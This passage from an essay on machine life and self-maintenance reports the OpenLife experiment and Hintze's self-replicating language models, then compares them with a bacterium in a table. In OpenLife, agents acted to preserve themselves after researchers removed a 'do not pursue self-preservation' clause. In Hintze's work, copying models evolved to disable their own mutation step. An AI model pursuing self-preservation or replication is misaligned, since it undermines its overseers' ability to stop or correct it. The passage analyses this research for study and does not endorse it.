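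The agent's resistance also doesn't show that it would run down if it didn't resist, or that it makes any of the structures through which it works. On the self-maintenance condition, a system has goals of its own because it keeps itself in existence, whereas this agent tries to stay in existence because it already has a goal. Anyone who thinks that the goal really belongs to the user can say the same about the agent's self-preservation.

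### Six agents on a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) moved the idea from the grid to the internet. They ran six agents for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, when the project was still under way. Two agents used a Claude model, two used Gemini, one used GPT and one used a smaller model on a local machine. The agents could post online, write and run code, and receive payments. Each model call cost money from a budget, and running out counted as death.

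A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so each agent had a memory that the program searched on its behalf, and text files that described who it was and how it should act. The program gave the model these files each time the agent woke, and the agent could rewrite them. Early on, a timer woke the first agent, sami, every five minutes, and sami used most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. After Masumori and colleagues lengthened the interval, sami rewrote its description of itself to begin with a greeting to the next self that would wake up.

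The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going. From 9 May, Masumori and colleagues gave them a basic income of $15 a day. The only money an agent earned on its own came in the twelfth or thirteenth week, when a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's basic income, for a book of sami's essays. Masumori and colleagues comment that a model good at solving problems people give it is much weaker at finding problems whose solution would keep it going.

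Besides providing money, people opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made software changes that the agents asked for. Some of this help was necessary because websites require phone numbers and other proof that a user is human. People could also stop any agent.

Masumori and colleagues also changed the agents' instructions. The default instructions in the software they built OpenLife on describe an agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals, and include the clause "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, they removed this clause and the agents' habit of staying silent when idle. They told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world", and replaced the labels "Assistant" and "User" with "Self" and "Other" in the records that the agents read. Afterwards, a much larger share of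 the agents' messages was spontaneous, meaning nobody had written to them in the previous 15 minutes. Masumori and colleagues say they can't separate what emerged on its own from what the new wording produced.

The agents did act to preserve themselves, at least after people had told them that they were alive. It is less clear that they would have deteriorated otherwise. Without money, the calls to the model would have stopped, but the agents' memory and files would have stayed on disk, and the agents could have resumed after the next payment. An accounting rule determined when an agent counted as dead, and the people in charge changed that rule when it was about to apply.

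The most interesting question is whether the agents produced their own constraints. A file of instructions on how to act shapes what the model writes during a session and normally doesn't change in the process, which is roughly what Montévil and Mossio mean by a constraint. The agent's actions then lead to a new version of the file. If the identity file shapes the sessions that rewrite the policy file, and vice versa, the two look like a small closed set. They resemble the habits in Barandiaran's theory, except that an unused file doesn't fade. The agents' activity determines what the files contain, but the files would last without it. Masumori and colleagues claim neither closure nor autopoiesis for their system.

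### Language models that copy themselves

A language model can also make other language models. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) examines whether models that do this could count as alive under the Darwinian definition, which requires reproduction, inherited variation and selection. Copying a model's file doesn't meet this definition, because a perfect copy introduces no variation.

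Hintze used a "genome", a program only 1,791 bytes long. When it runs, it builds a new model with about 1.2 million parameters and trains it on the genome's own text. When prompted with "Let there be life!", the new model writes out the genome, and the cycle starts again. The model picks each byte at random from its predicted probabilities, so it sometimes makes copying errors, which are the mutations. Of the 20 offspring in each of three generations, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and the rest carried fatal errors. But when Hintze added comments, which the program ignores, a harmless misspelling passed to later generations.

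Selection improved a population of 100 poorer copiers. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies among an organism's offspring rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent, mainly because two mutations made the models wider and made them learn faster. In a different design, the models passed on their weights, and their code included an instruction to mutate those weights. The same two-character change arose independently in 12 populations and turned that instruction into a comment, so it no longer ran. After that, the models copied themselves perfectly and the populations stopped evolving.

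Large models are much harder to reproduce by teaching. Hintze had a model with 0.6 billion parameters train a successor on its own output. After training on two billion words and word-pieces, which took about two days on a rented processor, the successor copied the genome well but had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests.

These replicators come close to the circle of programs that Mossio and colleagues described. A genome writes a trainer, the trainer makes a model, and the model writes a genome. Each step halts while the cycle continues, so such a circle doesn't need a program that never halts.

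But an environment that Hintze calls "the box" runs the genome and the trainer, and draws the samples. Hintze compares it to the cell that a virus infects, and points out that no organism makes everything it needs. This is a good defence of calling the replicators alive in the Darwinian sense, but a weaker defence of calling them self-maintaining, because the box performs most of the functions that closure requires a system's own constraints to perform.

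No single replicator acts to preserve itself either. It makes offspring, and its own file would last indefinitely if it made none. Saborido and colleagues treated parent and offspring as one system, but they required a continuous material connection between the two. Here the offspring receives only a string of text, so the whole lineage does not count as a system by their standard. The frozen populations also show that selection can make lineages better at copying themselves while leaving them unable to respond if the box ever changed.

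The answers for all these machines compare with the bacterium's as follows:

| System | Acts to preserve itself? | Would run down if it did not? | Produces its own constraints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fuel-seeking Turing machine (imagined) | Yes | Its activity would, its parts would not | No |
| Homeostat | No, only the position of its magnets | No | No, it selects among settings |
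| Di Paolo's robots | No, only the activity of their neurons | No | Only connections inside a simulation |
| Soft robot (proposed) | Yes, if it works as intended | Its body can suffer lasting damage | Only if it can rebuild its material |
| Agents on the grid | Some did | Only by a rule of the program | No |
| OpenLife agents | Yes, after the change of instructions | Calls would stop, files would last | Only the contents of their files |
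| Self-replicating language models | No, they make copies | No | The genome and the model, but not what runs them |

In the software cases, the constraints that a system produces are files, which don't wear out when the system stops running. The soft robot would have parts that do wear out, but someone else would have made them. A cell has to keep remaking the parts it loses, and no machine in the table does that. The dispute over Rosen's proof doesn't show that a machine couldn't, but the machine would have to rebuild its own working parts, and a better language model would not by itself bring that closer.
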